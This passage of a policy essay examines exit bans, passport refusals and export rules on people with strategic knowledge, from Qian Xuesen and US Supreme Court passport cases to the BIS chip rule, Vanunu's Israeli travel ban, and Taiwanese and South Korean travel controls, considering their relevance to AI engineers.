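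The State Department's *Telegram 1455 from Geneva* records Johnson's claim that his government had lifted its restrictions unilaterally to show goodwill. Wang concludes that the wish to exchange the students for Americans in China did more to free them than any humanitarian or technical argument. The timing supports Wang, because the order had lasted almost five years and ended three days after the airmen's release, and nothing suggests that Qian's knowledge of rockets had become harmless by then.

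Johnson also told the Chinese that they were wrong to speak of exit permits. In the State Department's *Despatch 2 from Geneva*, he explained that a foreigner who wanted to leave the United States made travel arrangements and left, so the government had needed individual orders to stop the few it wanted to keep. The distinction has some legal value, since individual orders leave everyone else free to go.

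### Whether the ban backfired

In China, Qian became director of the Institute of Mechanics at the Academy of Sciences and then organized the country's rocket and missile programmes. Wang writes that the government decided to start its missile programme in large part because he had returned. China flew a home-built copy of a Soviet missile in 1960, tested a missile with a live nuclear warhead in 1966 and launched a satellite in 1970.

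By withdrawing Qian's clearance and trying to deport him, the United States probably drove away a man who had lived there for 15 years. Dan Kimball, a senior Navy official who had tried to keep him in the country, called his treatment "the stupidest thing this country ever did". The usual verdict, that the United States created its own problem, fits those actions but not the exit ban, which only delayed Qian once he had decided to leave. Without the ban, China would have had its leading rocket expert in 1950, just as it was about to go to war with the United States.

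So the ban gained the United States time, though it is hard to say how useful that time was. Officials reportedly expected Qian's knowledge to become obsolete while he had no access to classified research, and some of it must have. But he kept teaching and publishing, and his 1954 textbook, *Engineering Cybernetics*, covered the theory of automatic control, which is useful for guiding missiles. His ability to train engineers and organize a large programme did not become obsolete.

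China could not have made full use of him in 1950 anyway. It had just come out of a civil war, had little of the industry that missiles require, and did not receive Soviet missiles to copy until the late 1950s. The five-year ban may therefore have delayed Chinese missiles by much less than five years.

Critics of Qian have sometimes exaggerated what he took with him. In a 1998 briefing, the Defense Intelligence Agency said that he had worked on the Titan missile and carried its technology to China. Aftergood (2008), in *Tsien Hsue-shen and the Secret*, points out that the government awarded the first Titan development contract in October 1955, after Qian had left. China gained mostly Qian's skill, which the government could not have kept in California by searching his luggage.

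The ban seems to have changed more minds among the students. Many found jobs at universities and companies while they waited, because the government relaxed its limits on their employment. In June 1954, the two governments were discussing a list of 124 people, of whom only 57 apparently wished to return to the mainland. The Committee on Educational Interchange Policy, an American group that studied student exchanges, counted about 150 people whom the United States had held after 1951. Apparently only 39 of them left between the summer and the end of 1955, though some may have gone later. Still, a scientist who has spent four years building a career and a family in Boston has less reason to leave, and the jobs may have mattered as much as the ban.

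Officials were poor at choosing whom to hold. In 1950 they stopped the famous professor but let Deng Jiaxian go home to China after he finished a doctorate in nuclear physics at Purdue that year. Deng became a main architect of China's nuclear weapons. Of the 23 scientists whom China honoured in 1999 for their work on its nuclear, missile and satellite projects, nine had returned from abroad between 1949 and 1957. An exit ban works only if officials can tell in advance which young researchers will matter.

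It is also uncertain whether better treatment would have kept most of the other scientists who returned to China. *Migrating Minds* (Fu, Jiang and Lan, 2025) studied Chinese scientists who earned American doctorates between 1945 and 1958. It found that contact with an association Chinese Communists had set up to encourage return influenced them more than the local intensity of McCarthyism did. One more association member near a university raised a graduate's yearly chance of returning by about 0.3 percentage points. The data exclude Qian, who took his doctorate in 1939, and few graduates suffered anything like what he did.

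### Passports for American scientists

The orders used on Qian did not apply to American citizens, but from 1941 most citizens needed a valid passport to leave for a country outside the Western Hemisphere. The State Department could therefore keep a scientist from going to Europe by refusing a passport, but it could not block a trip to Mexico this way.

Linus Pauling, a chemist at Qian's university, applied in January 1952 for a passport to attend a Royal Society meeting on proteins in London. Pauling campaigned against nuclear weapons and had supported several left-wing causes. Ruth Shipley, who ran the State Department's Passport Division, replied that the trip "would not be in the best interests of the United States". Pauling swore that he was not and never had been a Communist, but the department still refused. After scientists in several countries protested, it gave him a limited passport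 that summer for England and France. In 1954 it refused him a passport for a trip to India. That November he won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and the department issued a passport in time for the ceremony in Stockholm.

Because of the refusal, Pauling missed a meeting at which colleagues planned to discuss his theories. A popular story holds that it also kept him from discovering the structure of DNA, because he would have seen Rosalind Franklin's X-ray photographs in London. This is doubtful, since his colleague Robert Corey did go to London and saw some of her work, and Pauling himself was in England a few months later but did not visit her laboratory.

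The State Department did not say that Pauling knew anything dangerous, but it came closer to saying so about Martin Kamen, who co-discovered carbon-14. Kamen had worked on the wartime atomic project and lost his job over a dinner with Soviet officials. The department refused him a passport from 1947 until he sued and won one in 1955. Officials suspected him of leaking secrets but never charged him. In most cases of the period, though, a scientist's opinions and friends mattered more than his research.

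### Four Supreme Court decisions

The artist Rockwell Kent wanted to visit England and attend a peace congress in Helsinki. The Passport Office denied him a passport because he was allegedly a Communist and had long followed the party line, and it would not consider his application further until he swore an affidavit about party membership. Kent refused, as did Walter Briehl, a psychiatrist who planned to attend a medical conference. The Supreme Court decided their cases together in *Kent v. Dulles* (1958).

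By five votes to four, the Court held that "the right to travel is a part of the 'liberty'" that the Fifth Amendment protects, so the government cannot take it away without due process of law. But it decided the case on the narrower ground that Congress had not clearly authorized the Secretary of State to refuse passports because of a person's beliefs and associations. Congress had given the Secretary power over passports, but in practice secretaries had refused them mainly to people who were not loyal citizens or were trying to escape the law, and the Court would not assume that Congress had meant the power to go further. It left open whether Congress could expressly authorize such refusals.

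On the same day, the Court also ruled for Weldon Bruce Dayton, a physicist who had accepted a research job at the Tata Institute in Bombay. The State Department had refused him a passport partly because of confidential information linking him to people it suspected of espionage. *Dayton v. Dulles* is less famous than *Kent*, but it more closely resembles the case of a strategic technologist who takes a job abroad. Dayton won for the same reason as Kent, so the Court never decided whether secret evidence could justify keeping a physicist at home.

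Congress explicitly made it a crime, in the Subversive Activities Control Act of 1950, for members of a registered Communist organization to apply for or use a passport. The Supreme Court struck down that provision by six votes to three in *Aptheker v. Secretary of State* (1964). Herbert Aptheker, who edited a Communist Party journal, and Elizabeth Gurley Flynn, who chaired the party, had brought the case.

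The Court accepted that national security was a proper aim, but found the provision far too broad. It applied whether or not members knew of the organization's illegal purposes, and regardless of where they wanted to go or why. A member who wanted to visit a relative in Ireland or read manuscripts in Oxford would have committed a crime by applying for a passport. Congress had less drastic ways to protect the country. This reasoning is the closest American equivalent to the Article 12 test, and the European Court criticized Russia four decades later for the same failure to consider the purpose of a trip. However, *Aptheker* concerned political association, which the First Amendment also protects, so a law about technical knowledge would not have that extra weakness.

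The government fared better in court when it restricted travel to a particular place. After the United States broke off relations with Cuba in January 1961, the State Department made American passports invalid for travel there without special permission. Louis Zemel of Connecticut asked to go as a tourist, to satisfy his curiosity and become a better-informed citizen. In *Zemel v. Rusk* (1965), the Supreme Court upheld the department's refusal by six votes to three. It found that Congress had authorized restrictions on particular areas, and that the danger from Cuba, less than three years after the missile crisis, justified this one. The ban applied to all citizens regardless of their beliefs.

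*Zemel* would support barring Americans from one hostile country, but it gives much less support to a ban on leaving the United States at all, since Zemel could still visit every country for which his passport was valid. The Court declined to decide whether he could be prosecuted if he went to Cuba anyway. Two years later, in *United States v. Laub*, it held that the passport laws did not make such a trip a crime.

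*Haig v. Agee* (1981) is the government's best precedent. Philip Agee had worked for the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and had promised to publish nothing about it without permission. In 1974 he announced a campaign to expose its officers and agents, and he travelled from country to country to identify them. In 1979, while he was living in West Germany, the Secretary of State revoked his passport under a regulation on activities abroad that are likely to cause serious damage to national security or foreign policy.

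The Court upheld both the regulation and the revocation by seven votes to two. It inferred Congress's approval from a long-standing executive policy that Congress had never rejected, an approach more generous to the government than the one it had taken in *Kent*. It described the freedom to travel abroad as subordinate to national security and foreign policy, and subject to reasonable regulation. Agee was entitled only to a statement of reasons and a prompt hearing after the revocation, not to a hearing before it.

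Agee's conduct limits how far the case reaches. He had held secrets, broken a contract and declared a plan to do harm, and for the purposes of the lawsuit he did not contest that his activities were likely to cause serious damage. He was also already abroad, so the revocation pressed him to come home rather than stopping him from leaving. An engineer who only wants a job in Abu Dhabi has done none of the things Agee did, but a government lawyer could argue that building a dangerous AI system for a foreign employer is also an activity abroad that damages national security.

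### What a government could do today

Suppose an engineer who is an American citizen, holds no classified information and faces no charge decides to join an AI company overseas. No federal law lets officials forbid the trip because of what the engineer knows. The State Department could try to refuse or revoke the engineer's passport under the regulation it used against Agee, which remains in force with much the same wording. It would have to cite harmful activities rather than knowledge, give reasons and offer a hearing. A 1991 statute also bars the department from refusing a passport because of speech, beliefs or associations that the First Amendment would protect at home.

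Restrictions on destinations are narrower than they were in Zemel's time. Since 1978 Congress has allowed them only for countries at war with the United States, places with armed hostilities, and places where travellers' health or safety is in imminent danger. The State Department has used the last ground to bar most American travel to North Korea since 2017. It could not use that ground to stop engineers from working in Shanghai merely because China competes with the United States in AI.

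Congress could pass a new law restricting departure, but the Supreme Court has never decided how strictly judges should review such a law. *Aptheker* points towards close scrutiny and *Agee* towards deference. In *Maehr v. Department of State* (2021), a federal appeals court required only a rational basis for revoking the passports of people with large unpaid tax debts. But a tax debtor can end the restriction by paying, as Peltonen could by doing his military service, while an engineer has no similar way to end a ban. A narrow law aimed at people about to do specified work for a hostile military might be upheld. A ban on leaving for everyone with advanced AI skills would probably fail under *Aptheker*. Even if a treaty called for such a ban, Congress would still have to comply with the Constitution.

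People who do hold secrets have agreed to give up some freedom to travel. Since 2017, government employees with security clearances have generally had to report private foreign trips in advance and get approval. The usual penalty for ignoring the rule is loss of the clearance, and border officers do not stop the traveller. The rule is milder than Russia's system and stops applying when the person leaves the job that requires the clearance.

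Foreigners in the United States are in a much weaker position, because the rules used against the Chinese students never fully disappeared. As of July 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Control of Aliens Departing from the United States* still lists the kinds of non-citizen whose departure counts as harmful to the country. They include anyone with scientific or technical expertise that a hostile or potentially hostile country could use to defeat American or allied military operations. The Department of Homeland Security has a parallel rule in the same code, under *Controls of Aliens Departing from the United States; Electronic Visa Update System*. Both rules remained in place while Congress punished the Soviet Union for its exit controls through the Jackson–Vanik amendment.

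An officer who has reason to believe that a foreigner fits this description must serve a written order not to leave. The order becomes final after 15 days unless the person asks for a hearing. At the hearing, the person may bring a lawyer and question witnesses, but the government may rely on evidence that the person never sees. A regional official makes the final decision, and there is no administrative appeal.

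The rule gives more protection than a Chinese researcher under travel approval receives, because it is public and includes a hearing. It would still be hard to defend under the Article 12 test, which covers foreigners as well as citizens. The category for technical knowledge applies if an enemy "might" use what the person knows, while the category for defence information applies only if officials believe the person is likely to disclose it. The rule also sets no time limit and does not require officials to consider a milder measure. Its wording could cover a Chinese citizen who trains models for an American AI company, although the government would have to connect that work to military operations.

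### The rule on US persons

In October 2022 the United States tried to slow China's production of advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, restricted what American engineers already working in Chinese chip factories could do there. An exit ban could not have stopped these engineers, because they had left the United States years before.

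Export rules usually apply to goods, software and technical data, but this one applies to "US persons", meaning American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, people with refugee or asylum status, American companies, and anyone physically in the United States. An American citizen working in Wuhan needed a licence from BIS even if the machine involved was Japanese and contained no American parts.

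BIS relied on an existing law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the government regulate Americans' activities related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and foreign military intelligence. BIS reasoned that advanced chips made in China could contribute to such weapons or intelligence work, so it used its power to inform the public that certain work required a licence. The argument is weak for a factory that makes phone processors, but it allowed BIS to act without waiting for a new law.

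The general export regulations define "support" for weapons programmes very broadly. It includes any contract, service or employment that the person knows may assist the forbidden use. For chips, BIS listed narrower activities:

- shipping, sending or transferring an item that the person knows will help develop or produce chips at a covered factory in China;
- facilitating such a shipment or transfer;
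- servicing such an item.

The rule covered factories that made logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or with non-planar transistors, and factories that made memory chips beyond set limits, such as flash memory with at least 128 layers. BIS explained later that month that the rule applied to people who authorized deliveries, carried them out or serviced the equipment, but not to clerical staff who only prepared shipping documents.

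On a close reading, the rules did not forbid a job at a Chinese chip factory in itself. An American who improved a production process without ordering or repairing any equipment might have been within the law. Few people wanted to test that, since a wilful violation of export law can carry a sentence of up to 20 years in prison.

Companies responded within days. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. The American equipment makers KLA and Lam Research withdrew employees from Yangtze Memory, China's leading maker of flash memory. The Financial Times reported that Yangtze Memory had asked American staff in core technical jobs to leave. Naura, a Chinese equipment maker, told its American engineers to stop work on certain projects. The Wall Street Journal found at least 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese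 chip companies.

Some American executives in the industry stayed and took legal advice, and others moved to different duties, so claims on social media that every American had resigned overnight were exaggerated. Gerald Yin, the founder of the Chinese toolmaker AMEC, had spent decades in Silicon Valley and become an American citizen, but by 2025 his company's annual report listed him as Chinese.

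Yin's change of nationality shows how a person can escape the rule. Citizens who renounce their citizenship and permanent residents who give up their status can work for any chipmaker if they stay outside the United States. That is hard for someone with a house in California or children at an American university. The rule therefore deters people more if they have stronger ties to the United States, and it is likely to be least effective on those most committed to China.

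An engineer under this rule can still fly to Shanghai, live there and come back. The rule barely restricts the right to leave, although it can end a career. It also weakens the case for any exit ban on the same people, because this milder measure took engineers out of jobs in Chinese factories within a week.

BIS revised the rule in October 2023. It now exempts people who work for companies headquartered in the United States or in listed allied countries, so an American at ASML no longer needs a BIS licence under this provision, though Dutch export law still applies. The rule now mainly affects Americans employed by Chinese companies. The revision also extended the controls to Macau, to other countries under American arms embargoes, and to work on certain chipmaking tools. In December 2024 BIS changed the technical limits for memory chips.

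### Extending the approach to AI

BIS has already applied the older weapons provisions to AI. In May 2025, it issued guidance warning that Americans may need a licence to support the training of AI models for Chinese parties if they know the models will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning does not cover an American who tunes a shopping assistant for Alibaba. The licence requirement is also hard to enforce because it depends on knowledge, and an engineer may train a general model without learning who will use it.

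Some members of Congress have wanted to give BIS broader powers. The ENFORCE Act, a bipartisan House bill of 2024, would have allowed BIS to require licences for Americans' work on certain AI systems without linking the work to a weapon. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by a large majority, but it lapsed when that Congress ended.

Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri went further in January 2025, days after DeepSeek's success shook American technology shares. His Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act would forbid US persons to conduct AI research and development in China, or to do it elsewhere for or with a wide range of Chinese organizations. It would also ban trade in AI technology with China and many investments in Chinese AI. The bill went to committee and will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

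The bill would not stop anyone from leaving the country, but its other effects would be far wider than those of the chip rule. An advanced chip factory is a fixed site whose output inspectors can describe in nanometres, whereas AI research happens on laptops and in seminar rooms. An American professor who wrote a paper with a student at a Chinese university might break the law without leaving the United States. Courts would probably consider whether a ban on joint research and publication violates the First Amendment, a question that rarely arises when BIS prohibits work such as repairing etching machines.

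A version with a better chance of surviving would name specific work, such as training models above a set amount of computing power, and exempt published research. To support a treaty that restricts AI development, it would also have to apply in every country that had not joined. Otherwise, an engineer barred from such work in Hangzhou could do it in another of those countries.

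## Israel, Taiwan and South Korea: travel limits on holders of sensitive knowledge

Israel, Taiwan and South Korea are democracies under military threat, and all three limit or monitor the travel of some people because of what they know. For more than 22 years, Israel has barred a former nuclear technician from leaving the country. Taiwan requires people who work on certain state-funded technologies to get approval before visiting mainland China. South Korea lets companies ask the government for the travel records of designated specialists, who remain free to go abroad.

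### Israel: Mordechai Vanunu

Mordechai Vanunu was a technician at Israel's nuclear research centre near Dimona from 1976 to 1985. He secretly photographed the site and gave the pictures to The Sunday Times in London in September 1986. His information suggested that Israel had enough plutonium for up to 150 nuclear weapons, according to *40 years later* (Hall, 2026), an article on the blog of a doctors' campaign against nuclear weapons. Israeli agents lured him to Rome, drugged him and shipped him to Israel before the newspaper ran the story. A court sentenced him to 18 years in prison for treason and espionage.

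The Supreme Court of Israel's *HCJ 5211/04* (2004) describes two orders that the authorities issued on 19 April 2004, two days before Vanunu's release. The interior minister forbade him to leave Israel for twelve months, using a 1948 emergency regulation that lets the minister keep anyone in the country if there is reason to suspect that their departure might endanger state security. A general imposed the second order, for six months, under regulations that Britain issued in 1945, when it ruled Palestine. Under it, Vanunu needed permission to go within 500 metres of an airport or border crossing or to enter an embassy, and he could not communicate with foreigners or use internet chatrooms.

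Human Rights Watch (2004) objected that the court that sentenced Vanunu had not provided for these extra punishments. His lawyers made a similar argument to the Supreme Court and added that the government wanted to frighten others who knew secrets. The state said it only wanted to prevent further disclosures.

Vanunu also challenged the emergency regulations themselves. Israel's Basic Law on human dignity and liberty says everyone is free to leave the country, but judges cannot use it to strike down laws that predate it. So they asked only whether the exit ban served the regulation's purpose and was proportionate. In July 2004 all three judges upheld the ban.

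Much of the case against Vanunu came from his own letters from prison. In 1998 he wrote that once he was free he would publish "all the secrets and information" he had about Israel's nuclear weapons. In 2000 he said he was willing to work for foreign intelligence services. Guards searching his cell before his release also found notebooks in which he had reconstructed the centre's installations and processes from memory, with many diagrams. He had translated his Hebrew notes into English. His lawyers said that he had been exercising his mind in solitary confinement, but the judges did not believe them.

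It was harder to establish whether Vanunu still knew any unpublished secrets. Frank Barnaby, the nuclear expert who had questioned him for The Sunday Times, gave a written opinion that Vanunu had told the newspaper everything he knew. But Barnaby could not know what Vanunu had held back. In a closed session without Vanunu or his lawyers, government experts told the judges that the notebooks contained secrets nobody had ever published. His lawyers had agreed to the closed session, but they could not question the experts about the most important evidence.

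The judges considered the ban proportionate because Israel could not control what Vanunu did abroad, so a partial restriction would not work. They also noted that the minister would have to reconsider the danger after a year.

They admitted that the restrictions inside Israel were "not very efficient". This weakens the case for the exit ban, because Vanunu, like the Russians who won in the European Court, might pass on a secret without travelling. Israel's case is still stronger than Russia's was, since it also restricts Vanunu's contact with foreigners and monitors his phone and internet use. But these restrictions make the exit ban more effective only by taking away more of his freedom.

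### Twenty-two years of renewals

The authorities have kept renewing the ban. JURIST's *Israel justice ministry extends travel ban for nuclear whistleblower* (2006) reported that the ministry had extended it for another year on the ground that Vanunu could reveal more military secrets. He said he had none left and wanted to start a new life abroad. In 2007 a court convicted him of having contact with foreigners and breaking the terms of his release, and he went back to prison for three months in 2010.

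The Supreme Court has repeatedly refused to intervene. In one decision, the judges wrote that Vanunu had proved he "cannot be trusted" (Glickman, *High Court rejects Vanunu's petition*). In December 2013 they agreed with him that the state should review the restrictions regularly and rigorously, but found that it had justified them for the time being, according to The Jerusalem Post. In June 2014 the Court refused to let him attend events in Britain, a decision that Amnesty International's *Israel* (2014) criticized. +972 Magazine's *High Court* reports that 54 members of Parliament had signed his invitation, and that the judges upheld the restrictions again less than six months after that petition.

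Vanunu married a Norwegian professor in 2015 and applied to join her in Norway. In December 2019 the Court rejected another appeal, citing a near certainty that he would publish what he knew if the state lifted the restrictions. In July 2024 he wrote that the authorities had renewed all the restrictions for another year. As of September 2026 he was 73 and, according to Hall, still could not leave Israel or speak to foreigners.

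Vanunu's main argument, that his information is out of date, has become stronger with time. He left Dimona in October 1985, so his newest information is about 41 years old, and Amnesty already called it irrelevant in 2014. Age alone does not settle the matter, just as it did not for the Soviet scientists. Israel has never officially confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, and a new first-hand account could cause diplomatic trouble even if it taught an enemy nothing. But avoiding diplomatic trouble is a poor reason to keep him from his wife, and the public cannot tell how much of the secret evidence concerns that risk.

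Vanunu's record since 2004 is ambiguous. He met foreigners in violation of the orders, but Hall reports no conviction for revealing another secret, and Vanunu has had many opportunities to reveal one in 22 years. The state could answer that surveillance and the threat of prison have deterred him. If so, the threat of prosecution may be a milder measure that works, at least while Israeli police can reach him.

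The 2004 exit ban came fairly close to passing the Article 12 test. The state had evidence about Vanunu's intentions, which Russia never offered about Bartik, and it limited the ban to one year. The ban's weakness was the regulation behind it, which requires only a suspicion and allows endless renewals. By 2026 the ban had lasted longer than his prison sentence, and it is very hard to call that length proportionate without evidence that particular facts from 1985 are still dangerous. Israel is a party to the Covenant but has not accepted the complaints procedure, so he cannot take his case to the Human Rights Committee. Israel's long-standing derogation from the Covenant concerns detention and does not cover the right to leave.

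### Taiwan: approval for visits to mainland China

Taiwan began restricting travel by technology staff in response to Chinese recruitment of its engineers. In May 2022 the legislature made economic espionage a crime and tightened the law on travel to the mainland (Taipei Times, 2022). According to the commentary, the changes were necessary for national security but might also restrict people and companies in science and technology.

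Taiwan's travel rule is in Article 9 of the Cross-Strait Act, which governs relations between people in Taiwan and on the mainland. Anyone who works on a "national core key technology" with enough government funding, through a commission, grant or investment, needs approval to travel to the mainland. The approval comes from a committee that includes the interior ministry, the National Security Bureau, the justice ministry and the Mainland Affairs Council, which handles relations with China. The requirement lasts for three years after the person leaves the job or the funding ends. The Act lets agencies extend that period for former officials who handled secrets, but not for core-technology staff.

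A separate regulation defines which funded projects subject their researchers to the travel limit. The project must have produced, or be expected to produce, a technology on the government's published list, and the state must provide more than half of its research budget. A chip engineer whose employer pays for the research can therefore travel to Shanghai without asking permission, even if the engineer knows more than anyone on a state-funded project.

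The official notes to this regulation seem to address the Article 12 test. They say that because the constitution protects freedom of movement, the threshold must protect the technology with the least harm to people. They add that those affected must be able to understand and foresee the rule, and that courts must be able to review it. Officials set the threshold at 50 per cent state funding because Taiwan's laws on state enterprises, procurement and companies already use that percentage. This makes the threshold clear, but a project with 49 per cent state funding can produce knowledge as sensitive as one with 51 per cent.

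Funding agencies decide which projects are covered. When the government changes its technology list, they have three months to check current and planned projects and any whose funding ended less than three years ago. A panel of at least five people, including academics and industry experts, then reviews the likely cases and invites the project leader to explain the work. If the panel decides that a project is covered, the agency lists the leader and the staff who know its technical secrets, and must tell them. Staff without that knowledge, such as a laboratory's accountant, should not be listed. A researcher who has already left a project may learn that it now counts as core technology, and so face a travel limit they did not knowingly accept in return for the grant.

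Taiwan's National Immigration Agency sends the listed names to exit control at airports and ports, under its operating rules for 2026. The agency's *Notice of Prohibiting Entry to the Mainland Area* states that the law forbids the people it is addressed to from entering mainland China without approval. They can still fly to other destinations, such as Tokyo or Paris.

For serving staff, the interior ministry's permit rules, as amended in December 2025, allow only five reasons for a visit:

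- a spouse or close relative has a registered household on the mainland;
- a spouse or close relative there is seriously ill or has died within the past year;
- the visit is for exchanges or meetings related to the person's work;
- the employer has sent the person to a particular event or agreed to their attendance;
- the person is only changing planes or ships on the way to another country.

Serving staff may apply to visit mainland China only for one of five listed reasons. Tourism is not on the list, and the rules also forbid serving staff to study there. Staff must normally apply seven working days before the trip and file a report within seven working days of returning. Former staff must also apply and report, but they are not limited to the five reasons.

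### Fines and enforcement in Taiwan

A core-technology worker who visits mainland China without approval faces a fine of NT$2 million to NT$10 million, which Liberty Times put at about US$65,000 to US$325,000 in 2023. A senior civil servant without access to secrets faces NT$20,000 to NT$100,000 for the same trip, according to Taipei City Government guidance (2023). The minimum fine for the technology worker is 20 times the civil servant's maximum.

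The same guidance describes a harsher rule for people who handle or approve state secrets. They need permission to travel to any country, even after leaving the post, and can be imprisoned for up to two years if they go without it. Staff at Taiwan's main weapons research institute also need approval for every trip abroad, under rules drafted by the defence ministry. The core-technology rule is therefore mild by comparison, and the state-secrets rules have more in common with Russia's.

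There seems to be no publicly reported fine against a core-technology worker. The rule is new, and the government published its first list, covering 22 technologies, only in December 2023 (Mao, Yu and Tien 2026, in *Investing In... 2026*). Enforcement of the older rule on civil servants gives some idea of what to expect. The Control Yuan, Taiwan's government watchdog, found that 55 senior civil servants had visited the mainland illegally between January 2013 and February 2024, and that 263 junior ones had broken the approval rules that apply to them by the end of 2023. It reprimanded the cabinet and two other bodies for failing to act on gaps they knew about in the system. These figures include only detected trips. A traveller can fly to Bangkok first and enter China from there on a permit that Beijing issues, which leaves little for Taiwanese border officers to find.

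Critics have also attacked the rule for covering too few people. While the government was still preparing it, the Economic Democracy Union, a Taiwanese civic group, argued that it would not do enough to stop the theft of trade secrets (Taipei Times, 2021). The funding threshold supports this criticism because it excludes much of the private research that foreign rivals presumably want most.

In November 2026 the government also proposed to lengthen the list from 42 technologies to 46, in fields that include chips, AI, drones and biotechnology, and expected to finish by the end of the year (SETN, 2026). Each addition can bring people under the system even if they broke no rule and their work has not changed. Taipei Times (2025) reports that the cabinet had also approved a bill requiring legislators to get approval for trips to China.

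Taiwan cannot join the Covenant because it is outside the UN treaty system, but a 2009 law gave the Covenant's rights force in domestic law. A researcher can therefore rely on Article 12 in a Taiwanese court, though not before the Human Rights Committee. The travel rule would probably meet the requirement of precision, because the list, the threshold and the three-year period are all public. The notes to the funding regulation mention both national security and the country's competitive advantage as aims, but only the first can justify a restriction under Article 12.

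Necessity is the hardest requirement for Taiwan's travel rule to satisfy, because a Chinese recruiter can meet the same researcher in Singapore, or in Hong Kong, which a different Taiwanese law covers. But police on the mainland can detain visitors, question them and search their laptops, and Taiwan has no embassy there to help. These risks are a good reason to treat the mainland differently from other places, but a weaker reason to refuse all tourism, since the government could instead require notice of the trip, a clean laptop and an interview afterwards. The rule might still pass the necessity test if the committee approves most requests quickly.

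### South Korea: designated specialists

South Korea passed its *Act on Special Measures for Strengthening the Competitiveness* (2022) to promote and protect industries such as chips, displays and batteries. Under Article 14, a company that holds a strategic technology can ask the industry minister to designate specialists who work on it. The company can then sign contracts with those specialists restricting moves to foreign competitors for a set period. If the company fears that technology will leak abroad, it can request the government's records of a specialist's entries and exits.

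These records show when someone left and returned. They could help a company notice that an engineer flies to China every second weekend, but they would not show whether the engineer is advising a rival or visiting a girlfriend. The company also receives them only after the trip. Article 14 does not let border officers stop a specialist on an employer's suspicion.

The scheme relies on the specialist's consent, so it looks much more like an employment agreement than a movement control. How free that consent is depends on what happens to people who refuse. An engineer may well sign to avoid a transfer away from the best project. South Korea asks specialists to consent to much less than Russia did, since they can still leave the country. But the European Court's doubt in *Berkovich* about standard contracts also applies to a clause that bars them from working for a foreign company for years.

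Critics objected mainly on privacy grounds. KED Global's *S. Korea to track engineers' travel to control tech leaks* reports their concern that the government could look up researchers' departures. People in the industry said the government should watch foreign companies and their recruitment schemes instead. The records could also discourage innocent travel if engineers expect awkward questions about, say, a holiday in Shanghai.

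The government had earlier planned a broader system. In December 2021 it proposed a database of people with core technologies, to be ready by 2023, which it would use to monitor their travel and job changes directly, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Core Technology' Companies Face Tougher Overseas Sales*. Direct monitoring would be more intrusive than checking one person's records because of a specific fear, and harder to reconcile with consent.

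It is unclear how often anyone has used Article 14. An official told KED Global in early 2022 that the government had not yet asked companies for the information, but the Act did not take effect until that August, so this is weak evidence of later practice. The industry ministry does not appear to have published the number of designated specialists or of requests for records. South Korea can also prosecute leaks, and has charged former Samsung employees with taking memory-chip technology to China.

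The rules can also affect foreign employees. In January 2023 Japan's trade promotion agency, JETRO, published a Korean law firm's analysis of the legal issues facing a Japanese chip engineer who leaves a South Korean company for a Japanese one. Such an engineer can return to Japan but may be barred from taking the new job.

South Korea's scheme raises few problems under the Article 12 test, because collecting records does not prevent anyone from leaving. The Covenant's right to privacy is more relevant. The Act's stated purpose includes developing the national economy as well as protecting security, which would matter if the government turned the monitoring into a requirement for travel approval. South Korea has accepted the Covenant's complaints procedure, so a specialist who had exhausted the local courts could complain to the Human Rights Committee.

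### The three measures compared

| | Israel: Vanunu | Taiwan: core-technology staff | South Korea: designated specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destinations closed | All | Mainland China, without approval | None |
| Consent | None | Not required, though many choose to join a funded project | Required |
| Time limit | One year at a time, with no limit on renewals | Three years after the work or funding ends | Set by contract for limits on work abroad |
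| Court review | Repeated, partly on secret evidence | Available in Taiwan's courts | Available if a dispute arises over the contract or records |

Israel imposes the harshest restriction of the three, but it also has the best evidence about the person it restricts. Taiwan and South Korea place much lighter restrictions on people who may never have thought of leaking anything. This is roughly what proportionality requires. A government that wanted to impose a ban like Vanunu's on a few thousand engineers would need equally strong evidence about each of them, such as a letter offering to work for foreign spies, and it would rarely have such evidence.

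Court review has made less difference in Israel than the table might suggest. Judges have examined the ban on Vanunu many times and accepted the state's secret evidence each time. The evidence may be good, but a judge who sees only the government's experts has little basis for rejecting their warning, and will be blamed for rejecting it if it turns out to be right. Vanunu, for his part, has no way to prove that he has forgotten what he saw at Dimona. A fixed end date protects the person without requiring a judge to risk overruling the experts. In Taiwan, for example, a researcher can visit Beijing three years after leaving a project.

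## Travel bans ordered by the UN Security Council

Israel, Taiwan and South Korea chose their own travel rules, but democracies also restrict people's movement because the UN Security Council requires it. A government can then tell a court that it had no choice, though human rights bodies have usually found that it had more choice than it claimed.

### Why the Council's orders come first

The Security Council has 15 members, five of which can veto its decisions. Article 25 of the UN Charter commits every UN member to "accept and carry out" those decisions. When the Council finds a threat to international peace, Chapter VII of the Charter lets it order measures such as trade embargoes, asset freezes and travel bans.

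Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a state's Charter obligations "shall prevail" over conflicting obligations under any other treaty. In a 1992 order in a case about the Lockerbie bombing, the International Court of Justice took the view that this priority extends to the Council's binding decisions. A Council order can therefore override the Covenant, which an ordinary treaty cannot do.

Article 24 of the UN Charter limits the Council by requiring it to act in line with the UN's purposes, which include respect for human rights. Many courts and lawyers also accept that the Council cannot order a state to violate the few rules that bind every state without exception, such as the bans on torture and slavery. The right to leave is very unlikely to be one of those rules, since states may derogate from it in an emergency.

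### Weapons scientists on the Council's lists

The Council's sanctions on Iran and North Korea name individuals, including scientists. In 2007 it listed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom it described as a senior scientist in Iran's defence ministry. At first the Council only asked states to watch the movements of most listed Iranians, but by 2010 it required states to refuse them entry. States must also refuse entry to people a Council committee has listed for their role in North Korea's weapons programmes. In 2009 the committee listed Ri Hong-sop, a former director of the Yongbyon nuclear research centre.

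These orders require states to refuse entry to listed people, but not to turn away their own citizens. They did not require Iran to keep Fakhrizadeh in Tehran. But if every other country obeys, the effect is close to that of an exit ban, because a listed person who is free to leave still cannot enter another country.

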